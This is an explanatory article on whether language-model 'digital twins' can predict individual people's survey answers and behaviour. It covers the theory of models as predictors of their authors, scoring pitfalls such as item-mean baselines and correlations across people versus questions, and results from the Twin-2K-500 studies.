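# Can language models predict what a particular person will say or do, and what does this show about how predictable people are?

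## What does it mean to predict a person from text?

A large language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since about 2023, social scientists have used these models to predict people. They give the model a record of someone's life or opinions, ask it a question that the person has also answered, and check whether the answers match. A model that is given one real person's record and has to answer as that person would is called a digital twin. Researchers hope to try out surveys and policies on twins before paying to survey people, and companies sell simulated respondents to clients who would otherwise pay for market research. The accuracy of these predictions also bears on the older question of how predictable people are.

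Suppose a survey asks whether the country spends too little, about the right amount or too much on public transport. Suppose also that Maria, a 52-year-old nurse, lives in a small Ohio town and drives to work. Someone wants to predict her answer without asking her.

### Learning to predict the next word

Developers build a language model by training it to predict text. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, show the model the start of a document, and have it assign a probability to every token that might come next. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model simply as the conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$, the probability of token $x_i$ given all the tokens before it. After "The buses here never run on", a good model puts most of its probability on "time". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers,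 called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and developers repeat this over an enormous body of text.

Although no step of the procedure refers to people, people wrote most of the text, and what a person writes next depends on what that person believes and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of Barack Obama's speeches, which a language model needs some model of Obama to continue well. To continue a quarrel on a web forum, it needs a similar model of each participant, including their goals and writing style.

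Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia in which each article had a single author of one of three types. One type believed the propositions in set A, another believed those in set B, and the third believed those in both, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them without author labels. Of the articles the trained network produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only the third type, close to the equal thirds in the data. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. So the network had learned to track the author's type, and its output depended on it.

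Andreas describes a 2017 experiment that found something similar with real text. Researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and its value predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive or negative.

But the encyclopedia has only three kinds of author, and the experiment with reviews covered only one attitude, so neither result shows that a model could tell Maria from the nurse on the next shift. Andreas claims only that models sometimes form approximate and partial representations of an author's beliefs and goals.

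The chatbots in everyday use have also gone through a second stage, called post-training. Developers take the finished text predictor, called a base model, show it dialogues between a user and an assistant, and reinforce the replies they prefer. Marks and colleagues think this mostly picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can simulate. If they are right, building a twin of Maria on a chatbot means asking a model that has been trained to play the Assistant to play Maria instead.

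### Yudkowsky's argument and the replies

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that a model that predicts people does not have to work like a person, and that predicting people is harder than being one. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) One of his examples is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula computes from a text and that nobody can feasibly turn back into the text. A writer can easily produce the list by choosing each text first and computing its hash, but a model predicting the list from left to right is given the hash first and would have to work out the text from it.

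Yudkowsky sees the same asymmetry in human error. Maria may misremember the local bus fare without any effort, but an outsider has to know a great deal about her to predict which wrong figure she will give. An actress with that knowledge could play Maria, mistakes included, without being prone to the mistakes herself. In his extreme example, someone who has to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading the speaker's entire social media history, and gives "mongo" a 20% chance of coming next. He wrote that no model was at that level, but that training pushes models toward it. Since this task is different from being human and harder, he would find it surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

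The fullest reply came from Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. Kulveit agreed that the task can demand more than human ability but rejected most of the rest of Yudkowsky's argument. Kulveit argued that a model, like a brain, has limited computing resources and will use them where they reduce its errors most. A model can often predict a person's systematic errors with the least computation by running something like the thought process that produced them. Random errors are as unpredictable as lottery numbers, so no realistic system would devote much effort to them. We therefore can't infer much about what a given model has learned from what the training task would reward in the limit.

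Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, agreed with Yudkowsky that GPT is a predictor, but asked which comes first. The model might do useful thinking of its own as a means of predicting people's words, or its useful thinking might come out of predicting those words. One could compare a model's direct forecast of how a news story turns out with the forecast it reaches by predicting, step by step, how a human would reason about the story. If the step-by-step forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. Christiano expected this to remain an empirical question for a long time.

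A reader who reviewed *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* for the forum LessWrong pointed out that its examples concern the training task, while its title is about what the trained model is. The reader added that developers now train models in several other ways as well, so the pure text predictor has become a somewhat academic case. The blogger Scott Alexander also distinguishes the training task from the trained model in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that a person doing a sum is not thinking about predictions, even though, according to an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input.

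In Maria's case, Yudkowsky seems right that the human origin of the training text sets no upper limit on how well a model might predict her, but that is no reason to think any existing model comes close to predicting her perfectly. Kulveit's distinction is more useful in practice. A model might infer the lasting facts about Maria that explain some of what she says, but no practical amount of computation or data is likely to help it predict what she says because of a slip or a passing mood.

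### Four things to predict

"Predicting people" covers at least four tasks, and a model can do well at one and fail at another. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose half of all adults live in cities and half in small towns. In the cities, 65% answer "too little" to the transport question, 30% "about right" and 5% "too much". In the small towns, the figures are 45%, 40% and 15%.

The easiest target is the average answer of the whole population, which here is 55% "too little", 35% "about right" and 10% "too much". That may be all a pollster needs, and a model can predict it without any information about Maria. Differences between groups are a harder target, such as the 20-point gap between city and town on "too little". A model could get the national figures right and still predict a gap of 5 or 50 points.

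The third target is one named person's answer. Maria says "about right". A model given only her group would predict "too little", the most common answer in small towns too, and would be wrong. To predict her answer correctly, it needs something from her own record, for instance a remark that the county's new bus goes past her house empty every morning.

Predicting individuals well does not guarantee an accurate prediction of the population either. A model that answers "too little" for everybody is right about 55% of people, but it cannot tell any two of them apart, and it predicts a unanimous population. Actual digital twins do not fail this badly. But Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), who built twins of 1,052 Americans, warn in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* that a simulation can predict each person's answers well and still make the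 sample as a whole too uniform.

Last, a model can try to predict what the person goes on to do. A model that correctly predicts Maria's survey answer could still be wrong about what she does in November, when her county votes on a sales tax to pay for buses. She might vote for the tax despite her survey answer because a patient of hers cannot drive, or she might work a double shift and not vote at all. The vote could also raise her taxes, unlike the survey.

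### How to build a digital twin

Researchers first collect text about the person. It can be a line of demographic facts, a paragraph Maria writes about herself, her answers to a long survey, her social media posts or the transcript of an interview. The text given to the model is called her persona. Park and colleagues collected everything on this list except the posts. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, starting with their life story and asking follow-up questions. Participants said about 6,500 words each on average.

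Next, the researchers set aside the questions whose answers they want to predict, called held-out questions. The model must not see the person's answers to them. If Maria's record contains her answer on transport spending, the model can copy it, and a match would not show that it can predict her answer. An interview can also ask nearly the same thing in other words, so Park and colleagues screened 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions for such overlap, first with a language model and then by hand, and dropped 27 survey questions.

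The researchers then write the prompt, the text the model receives. In the study by Park and colleagues, it starts by telling the model to simulate one specific real respondent and to answer exactly as this person would, using only what it can infer from the materials. The person's record comes next, followed by up to four questions with their answer options. The model has to return one of the options word for word. For Maria it might return "about right", and the researchers compare that with the box she ticked.

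A bare answer does not show how confident the prediction was. Researchers can ask the model to state a probability for each option, as Park and colleagues did for 200 of their participants. With some models, they can instead look up the probability the network assigns to each option's tokens. These two figures can differ. *Express Your Doubts* (2025), a paper that argues against basing estimates about the world on token probabilities, distinguishes the chance of an event from the chance that someone writes it down. The two match only if the writer's beliefs are accurate and the writer intends to report them faithfully. A chatbot trained to give its single best answer might put 99% on the tokens for "about right" but give 60% when asked for percentages, and a twin's reported "probability" could be either kind of figure.

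All of this is prompting, which puts Maria's record in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on other people's records and answers, so that it learns how people who talk like Maria tend to answer the transport question. Park and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They split their participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers with a model trained on the other four.

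The fine-tuned model has an advantage because it has learned from hundreds of people's answers to the same question, while the prompted model has only Maria's record and its general knowledge. But fine-tuning this way requires those answers, so it can't be used for a question nobody has been asked yet. Park and colleagues also caution that fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks outside the new training data.

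### From Facebook likes to simulated customers

The idea of predicting people from their written or digital traces is older than chatbots. In the 2010s, psychologists used fairly simple statistics to predict people's personality and politics from the Facebook pages they had liked. By 2023, political scientists were giving language models short demographic profiles and collecting the models' answers into synthetic samples, which are sets of simulated respondents that stand in for a group.

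Park and colleagues then built twins of real people on a large scale for the first version of their study, in November 2024. Stanford HAI's policy brief on that version, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), describes how the whole interview transcript went into the prompt each time someone asked a twin a question. The first version used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the current one uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

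By 2026 simulated respondents were a business, and three of the study's authors had co-founded a company, Simile, which advertises "a foundation model that predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale". In *Predicting human behaviour*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford contrasts this claim with an objection from the researcher Dokyun Lee. Lee argues that language models are very good at finding patterns in data, so they can easily reproduce cases they have seen and fill in cases that lie between them, but this doesn't show that they can handle a new kind of situation. The laws of physics apply to new situations because they describe what causes motion. People adapt and differ from one another, and a model of what they have written so far contains no such laws. Yet clients pay for predictions about new products and coming elections, for which there is no data yet to check the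 model against.

The objection has more force against Simile's claim about "any situation" than against a held-out survey question. Maria's answer about transport was never in the training data, and a model that gets such answers right for many people, more often than it could from their groups alone, has learned something about them as individuals. Park and colleagues also point to evidence that simulations have sometimes predicted the results of experiments the model had not seen. But a question about buses is fairly close to what Maria's twin was given, which was two hours of her talking about her life and her town. How she would vote if the county proposed to replace the buses with driverless vans is further from that material, so a good score on the first question is weak evidence that the twin could predict her vote.

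## How can one tell whether a model has predicted the person or only the average?

Suppose Maria's twin answers 100 held-out questions and gets 70 right. As with the transport question, always giving the most popular answer would also do fairly well, getting perhaps 60 right. The twin's score would then reflect much less knowledge of Maria than it seems to. How much less depends on how the researchers score the answers and what they compare the score with.

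### Scores a model can earn without knowing the person

The simplest score is exact agreement, the share of answers on which the model picks the same option as the person. Write $x_{pi}$ for person $p$'s answer to question $i$, $\hat{x}_{pi}$ for the prediction, and $n$ for the number of answers compared. Then

$$\text{exact agreement} = \frac{\text{number of answers with } \hat{x}_{pi} = x_{pi}}{n}$$

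This works for questions whose options have no order, such as a person's religion. On a rating scale it is crude, since a prediction of 6 for someone who said 5 counts as just as wrong as a prediction of 1. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins in 19 new studies and scored them by distance instead:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum |\hat{x}_{pi} - x_{pi}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

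On a scale from 1 to 7, the range is 6, so predicting 6 when the answer is 5 scores $1 - 1/6$, or 0.83. But bad predictions also score high. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, a model that always predicted the bottom of the scale would score 0.5, and one that always predicted the middle, 0.75. In the 19 studies, random answers scored 0.63.

Normalized accuracy divides the model's accuracy by the participants' own test-retest agreement:

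$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{model's accuracy}}{\text{test-retest agreement}}$$

The field's best-known number is a normalized accuracy, which is a model's accuracy divided by how often participants give the same answer when retested. (Some papers use "normalized accuracy" for the distance score above, which doesn't involve retests.) Stanford HAI reported that the interview-based twins in the first version of the study by Park and colleagues were 85% as accurate as the participants' own second answers. In the current version, Park and colleagues put test-retest agreement at 79.5%. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everybody is right 59.3% of the time, so it has a normalized accuracy of 0.75 (59.3/79.5) without using any information about the particular person.

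A model can do well on these scores without distinguishing one person from another. For example, three people might answer one question 80, 90 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and another question 20, 30 and 10. The average answers are 80 and 20. A model that predicts 80 and 20 for everybody is off by 0, 10 and 10 points on each question, or 6.7 points on average, so its accuracy is 0.93. It also correctly puts the first question above the second for all three people. But because it predicts the same answers for everyone, its predictions don't show that the second person answers higher than the third.

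Models sometimes give nearly everyone the average answer. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports an example from a question about attitudes to change at work. Thirty people's answers averaged 2.07, with a standard deviation of 0.83. One model, given these people's profiles, answered 2 in 552 of 560 tries. Its average of 1.99 was nearly right, but its answers showed almost no differences between people. Varied answers don't prove that a model can predict individuals either. Another model's answers varied, but they followed a single line of the profile, on how relevant recent changes at work had been to the person. Its answers had a correlation of −0.94 with that line and −0.10 with the people's real answers.

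### Two correlations that are easy to confuse

A correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. Researchers can compute it from the same predictions in two ways:

$$r_p = \operatorname{Corr}_{i}(x_{pi}, \hat{x}_{pi}) \qquad\qquad r_i = \operatorname{Corr}_{p}(x_{pi}, \hat{x}_{pi})$$

The correlation $r_p$ compares one person's predicted and actual answers across questions, which shows whether the model predicts where that person answers high and where they answer low. The correlation $r_i$ compares predicted and actual answers to one question across people, which shows whether the model predicts who answers higher than whom.

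In the example, predicting the average answer to each question gives every person an $r_p$ of 1, although with only two questions any prediction that puts them in the right order would do the same. $r_i$ is undefined because the predictions for each question are the same for everyone, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0. The contrast between $r_p$ and $r_i$ remains with more questions. Nearly everyone gives high answers to some questions, so a model that predicts high answers to those questions gets a good $r_p$ for nearly everyone.

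The same digital twins can have a much higher correlation across questions than across people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had several language models play the same people in 17 tasks. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 72%. Correlations across questions were medium to large and well above a random baseline, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no better than the baseline. Peng and colleagues' twins averaged a correlation of 0.20 across people. They point out that the much higher correlation in the first version of Park and colleagues' study was computed across questions.

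Psychologists who study how well people judge each other's personalities distinguish "profile accuracy" (across one person's traits) from "trait accuracy" (across people on one trait), the terms used in *Accuracy in Judging Others’ Personalities*. Profile accuracy tends to be high because most people resemble the average person. In an example from *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood*, Paige may describe Tyler accurately just because she knows what people are usually like. Researchers therefore remove the average person's profile before they measure how well a judge knows a particular person.

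Correlation across questions is still useful for predicting how one person would rank several options. A shop deciding which of ten products to offer Maria, for example, needs to know which she would prefer. But it should first check whether the average customer's ranking predicts hers as well as the model does.

### Taking the average out

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, removed the average from the score itself. They first put every rating scale on a common range from 0 to 100. If $a$ is the lowest possible answer and $b$ the highest, an answer $x$ becomes

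$$z = 100 \times \frac{x - a}{b - a}$$

They then subtract the item mean $\bar{z}_i$, the average human answer to the question, from both the answer and the prediction. That leaves two deviations:

$$d_{pi} = z_{pi} - \bar{z}_i \qquad\qquad \hat{d}_{pi} = \hat{z}_{pi} - \bar{z}_i$$

De-meaned R² is the squared correlation between them, taken over all pairs of a person and a question at once:

$$R^2_{\text{dm}} = \operatorname{Corr}^2_{(p,i)}(d_{pi}, \hat{d}_{pi})$$

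A model that predicts the item mean for everyone always predicts a deviation of zero, so it gets no credit. The table adds a second model to the earlier example. This model ranks the three people correctly on both questions, but its predictions are 20 points too low on the first and 20 points too high on the second.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Accuracy | Correlation across people | De-meaned R² |
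|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 80, 90, 70 | 20, 30, 10 | | | |
| Item means | 80, 80, 80 | 20, 20, 20 | 0.93 | counted as 0 | counted as 0 |
| Right order, wrong level | 60, 70, 50 | 40, 50, 30 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.14 |

The second model is less accurate than the item means, although it is the only one of the two that can tell the people apart. Its de-meaned R² is still low because errors in the level it predicts for a question lower the score. If we instead subtract the model's own average from its predictions, its score rises to 1. When Ahn and colleagues made the same change in their main test, the score rose only from 4.4% to 5.7%, so wrong levels were not the main problem there.

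A model can achieve a good de-meaned R² by predicting differences between groups rather than between individuals. Subtracting the national average doesn't remove the difference between city and small town, so a model given Maria's town can still use it. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured this with 14,000 respondents to a European survey. They built a persona from each respondent's attributes, such as country and personal values, and estimated the typical answer of people with that profile. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated 0.59 with the typical answer for the profile but only 0.28 with the actual respondent's answer. For GPT-5-mini the figures were 0.55 and 0.26. The respondents' own answers correlated 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile, so using those typical answers as predictions would have predicted individuals better than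 either model did.

### Why cautious guesses score well

Psychologists had the same problem with human judges. In the early 1950s they often measured empathy by having a judge fill in a questionnaire as another person would and counting the errors. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed algebraically that such a score mixes several abilities. One is "stereotype accuracy", which is knowing how people in general answer each question. Another is "differential accuracy", which is knowing how people's answers to each question differ. The rest of the score depends on whether the judge uses the high or the low part of the scale as other people do, which need not involve insight.

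Cronbach also worked out how much a judge should differentiate between people. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of people's real answers to a question, $\hat{s}$ that of the predictions, and $r$ the correlation between the two. If the average prediction is right, the mean squared error is

$$s^2 + \hat{s}^2 - 2 r s \hat{s}$$

The squared error is smallest when $\hat{s} = r s$, where $\hat{s}$ is the spread of the guesses, $s$ is the spread of the real values, and $r$ is the correlation between the guesses and the real values. A teacher whose guesses of pupils' IQs have a correlation of 0.5 with the real IQs should therefore spread the guesses half as widely as the real IQs. Someone with poor information should treat people as nearly alike. Cronbach cites evidence that judges predicted a stranger better by describing a typical member of the stranger's group than by trying to describe the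 individual.

Suppose a twin's answers have a correlation of 0.2 with the person's, about what Peng and colleagues found, and people's answers to an item have a standard deviation $s$ of 10 points. Predicting the item mean for everyone gives a mean squared error of 100. A twin whose answers vary as much as real people's has an error of 160. Reducing the standard deviation of its answers to 2 points, the best value at this correlation, lowers the error to 96, only 4% better than the item mean. A twin whose answers vary as much as real people's beats the item mean on this measure only if its correlation is above 0.5.

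Good predictions for individuals vary somewhat less than people's actual responses do (variance compression). A researcher who wants a realistic sample therefore needs different output from one who wants the best prediction for a particular person.

### What to compare a twin with

Random guessing is the weakest baseline. It was right 35% of the time on the 150 survey questions that Park and colleagues scored. A model that does better can interpret the questions and predict, to some extent, how people tend to answer.

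A harder test is to compare the model's predictions with the best single answer for everybody. The best answer depends on how predictions are scored. The most common answer maximizes exact agreement, the mean minimizes squared error, and the median minimizes absolute error. Researchers have to compute it without the target person's own answer, as Ahn and colleagues did by averaging only other participants' answers.

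Someone who wants to know whether a twin has captured Maria needs this comparison, even if it is unfair to the model. The baseline uses other people's answers to the same question, which the model has to answer without seeing them, and some researchers have left out such baselines for that reason. Their objection is right about questions that nobody has been asked before, but for many others an older survey can supply the baseline. On 132 questions, Park and colleagues found that the most common answer in a public 2022 survey was right 56.3% of the time. For a new question, researchers can give the model an empty persona and use its answer as an estimate of the average person's.

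Researchers rarely compare a model's predictions with the item mean, which is the average answer to each question. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers, 52 of which applied a model's predictions in an empirical study. Only 6 of the 52 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the 6 reported how well the item mean would have predicted those answers.

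When a model's predictions are probabilities, the baseline should be too, namely how often other people chose each option. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested fourteen models that give a probability for every point of a scale, using the answers of 100 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions. All fourteen predicted those answers less well than the other respondents' answer frequencies did. But a regression trained on other people's profiles and answers beat the frequencies by only 1.0%. The profiles, which listed eleven facts such as age, position and years in the job, were evidently of little use for predicting a person's answers, at least for a regression trained on 163 people.

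The main use of a classifier trained on other people's answers is to show roughly how much information a person's record contains. If the classifier predicts people well and a language model with the same record does not, the model failed to use information that was there. If both do badly, the record may contain little useful information, or the classifier may have had too few people to learn from. Park and colleagues trained decision trees on demographics and all the other survey answers. The trees were right 72.6% of the time, about as often as their best prompted twins. Like the fine-tuned model, the trees had the advantage of other participants' answers to the same question, but they need little computing power and are an alternative wherever such answers exist.

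Comparing a twin with a model given only demographic facts shows whether the long record improved the predictions. In Park and colleagues' study, the demographic model was right 60.4% of the time, about one percentage point more than always guessing the most common answer. A twin that beats the item mean may still have learned nothing from a two-hour interview beyond what basic demographic facts would have provided.

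Finally, researchers can shuffle the predictions, so that Maria gets the answer predicted for someone else. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, point out that simulated answers could still match the human distribution, and even the effect of an experiment, after such a shuffle. A result that stays the same is therefore no evidence that the model can predict individuals. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned predictions within each study 10,000 times, de-meaned R² fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04%. So the original score, though small, was not due to chance, and it depended on using the right persona. But this test doesn't show whether the model predicted Maria herself or nurses in small towns in general. To find out, researchers would have to shuffle predictions only among people with the same demographic profile.

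### People's own consistency as a yardstick

Maria herself would answer some questions differently if asked again, because of slips and passing moods. Without retesting her, one can't tell whether a twin that is wrong 30% of the time has missed something lasting about her or only failed to match those slips and moods.

But test-retest agreement is not a strict ceiling. Take someone who says yes 80% of the time, independently each time. Two of this person's answers match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A model that always guesses yes is right 80% of the time, and its normalized accuracy is 0.80/0.68, or 1.18. In general, if a person picks option $k$ with probability $p_k$, then

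$$\text{self-agreement} = \sum_k p_k^2 \;\le\; \max_k p_k = \text{accuracy of the best constant guess}$$

The retest compares two noisy answers, whereas a good guess adds no noise. If a person says yes 80% of the time, a twin that said yes at random 80% of the time would look more lifelike than one that always said yes, but it would match the person only 68% of the time.

If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other and to the predictions, the retest correlation of people's deviations from the average equals the share of their variance that is stable signal. That share is the highest de-meaned R² a model could reach. Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.612 in one dataset, which puts the ceiling there at 61%. A person's own earlier answer explains only $0.612^2$, or 37%, of the variance in the later answer, because the earlier answer is noisy too.

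Researchers can also correct a correlation for noise with a formula from the psychologist Charles Spearman:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_{\text{person}} \, \rho_{\text{model}}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{person}}$ is the correlation between the person's two answers, and $\rho_{\text{model}}$ is the correlation between the answers from two runs of the model. For questions with ordered options, the correction raised the correlation between Park and colleagues' best prompted twins and their participants from 0.64 to 0.74. The corrected figure estimates how well the twin tracks people's lasting opinions, while the uncorrected one measures how well it predicts what someone like Maria will tick on a given day.

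The interval between the two surveys also matters. If it is too short, people may remember and repeat their first answers, and if it is too long, some will have changed their minds, which lowers the consistency against which the model is judged and makes the model look better. Park and colleagues waited two weeks. Their participants were more consistent on 108 of 131 questions than people in an earlier analysis, who answered the same questions two years apart, so the standard for the model was probably not too low.

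Questions that people answer inconsistently when asked again also tend to be harder for models. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.64 between inconsistency and difficulty over 68 questions and suggests that ambiguous questions are the cause. Lopsided questions could also explain the correlation. When nearly everybody gives the same answer, people tend to repeat it on a retest and a model can predict it easily, however clear the wording. High accuracy on a question with high retest consistency may therefore only mean that nearly everybody answered it the same way.

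### Answers the model may have seen

All these comparisons assume that the model is predicting, not remembering. The test is contaminated if the training data included the survey or experiment, or an article about it. Peng and colleagues found a likely case with the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the preselected option. Their twins showed the effect strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one.

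This kind of contamination mostly helps a model predict averages and well-known effects, because articles report that 55% of people want more spending on transport, not how each participant answered. But researchers increasingly publish individual answers too. Peng and colleagues built their twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions, and then released the answers to their 19 new studies. The training data of later models could therefore include the participants' own answers.

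*SimBench* (2025), a large benchmark, gives three reasons to think that contamination has not driven its results. Survey data are usually stored in files that web-scraping programs can't read as plain text. Even a model that had read thousands of individual responses would have to work out the distribution of answers for each subgroup. And on the surveys most likely to be in the training data, the best models scored only 60 out of 100. The first two reasons apply to raw data files but not to the reports and news stories that print the percentages. The third shows that the models haven't memorized everything, but not how much of the 60 comes from memory. The paper itself says that better methods of detecting contamination are needed.

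Researchers can test directly whether a model has memorized a published result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model a published study's reference and main claim, but no data, and asked for the size of the effect. The researchers flagged the study as possibly contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure. This test is rough, because a lucky guess would also be flagged and a model might have memorized an effect's direction but not its size. Using new questions is safer. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), few researchers do this or check for overlap with training data. It cites a count in which only one of 53 studies compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with people's predictions of the same data.

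When a model may have seen the test data in training, its failures are more informative than its successes. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested models on online comments that may have been in their training data. That exposure should have made the models respond more like people, so the true gap between them is, if anything, larger than the differences the paper found. Any agreement may be the result of the models having memorized the comments.

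The persona itself can also leak the held-out answer. Park and colleagues screened out near-duplicate questions and, when the model had to predict a personality trait, withheld every answer about that trait. Even so, they estimate that the answer appears in the interviews for about one scored question in ten and can be inferred from them for about four in ten. If Maria mentions unprompted that she never goes to church, a twin should use this, but it is then looking up her answer rather than working out what she would think. The researchers have not released the transcripts, for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't check how close the interviews come to the questions.

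A fine-tuned model can be tested on people it has never seen but on questions it was trained on. Its score is then weak evidence of how well it predicts answers to new questions. Ahn and colleagues tested one fine-tuned model and found that its de-meaned R² was 7.6% on the studies used in its training and 0.7% on held-out studies.

### The wording of the prompt

A twin's answers also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the person. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite findings that models' answers change with the order and labels of the options, and with changes of wording that don't affect people's answers. They also cite evidence that the probabilities a chatbot assigns to the first token of its answer often don't match the answer it writes. Wang and colleagues add that results depend on how researchers construct the persona and generate the response.

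The choice of prompt and settings can change a model's score by a large fraction. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, eight combinations of prompt, answer format, model and randomness setting gave de-meaned R² values from 3.9% to 6.2%. All eight predicted individuals poorly, but someone who reported only the best would have shown a score more than 50% higher than the worst, and part of that lead could be luck. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn of this with their own top scorer, which was the best of 47 models. Park and colleagues used 64 of their participants to choose among variants that did not differ in accuracy, and then used the same settings for everybody.

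## Do digital twins beat a description by age, income and party?

A demographic profile takes a minute or two to fill in, but the records behind most digital twins take hours, and researchers have to pay people for their time. Collecting the longer record is worthwhile only if a twin that has it predicts people better than a model given just their age, income, party and a few similar facts. A team based mostly at Columbia University tested this in 19 new studies, using records that anyone can download.

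### Two and a half hours of questions

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Database Report* how they collected these records, called the Twin-2K-500 dataset. In early 2025 they recruited 2,509 adults online, matched to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, and surveyed them in four waves. The 2,058 people who finished all four surveys spent almost two and a half hours on average and earned $37 each.

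The first three waves contained 500 questions. Of these, 14 were demographic, 279 came from personality tests, 85 measured cognitive abilities and 34 measured economic preferences such as patience and willingness to take risks. Another 48 came from 16 well-known experiments on errors of judgment, and the last 40 asked whether the participant would buy a product at a given price. The fourth wave repeated the 88 questions from the experiments and the pricing study two to four weeks after participants first answered them.

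In a first test, Toubia and colleagues gave a language model each person's other answers and had it predict these 88. The twins' accuracy, scored by how close each prediction was to the person's actual answer, was 71.7%. The participants' own second answers scored 81.7% against their first, so the twins' normalized accuracy, the ratio of the two scores, was 88%. But random answers scored 59.2%, a normalized accuracy of 72%. The twins got a little over halfway from random guessing to the participants' own consistency. Changing the model or the prompt format made little difference, with all eleven versions scoring between 68% and 72%.

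Toubia and colleagues also checked whether the twins reproduced the experiments' results. The participants showed the expected effect in 15 of the 16 experiments, and the twins fully reproduced seven of those. Some of the failures occurred because the twins gave correct answers that most people don't know. One experiment tests whether an arbitrary number influences people's guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The correct figure, 54, was given by 98.8% of the twins but only about 10% of the participants, which left almost no guesses among the twins for the number to influence. In another experiment, people had to decide whether to take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of the participants refused, compared with only 4% of the twins.

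This first test did not compare the twins with a demographic profile, so it could not show whether hundreds of extra answers improved the predictions. Most of the experiments were also famous enough that the model's training data may have included descriptions of them.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues, who include several of the dataset's creators, addressed both problems in their 2026 mega-study in *Science Advances*. Between April and June 2025 they invited the same participants back for 19 studies, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one. Some studies used established experiments and others new materials. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

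Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 given the person's full record, about 128,000 characters long. For comparison, the researchers also tested the model with only the 14 demographic facts, which include age, income, education, religion and party, and with no information about the person.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
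| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 19 studies did not include a retest. The 81.7% retest figure from Twin-2K-500 gives a rough idea of how consistent these people are, but it comes from different questions.

The full record did not make the twins detectably more accurate than the demographic facts, since a difference of 0.002 could easily be due to chance. Even compared with no information, the record added only 0.014, less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 7. It did help the model to rank people. The correlation of 0.197 is clearly higher than the 0.145 from demographics, although Peng and colleagues point out that it is only about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. (The model without information scored above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of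 a question, and its answers differed accordingly.)

Using other models did not change the result much. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. The original GPT-4.1, with its randomness setting at zero, did best overall, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. Centaur, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did worse.

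Correlations were higher than average for questions about cognitive skills, personality and people's dealings with technology, and lower for questions about politics and those where one answer looks more respectable than the others. Maria's opinion on transport spending would therefore be among the harder things for such a twin to predict.

### Better ranking with almost the same accuracy

The full record improved the ranking of people but not the accuracy. The contrast was sharpest in a study in which participants wrote about a recent event and then rated how much they felt a lack of control. The correlation across people was 0.105 with demographics alone and 0.555 with the full record, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

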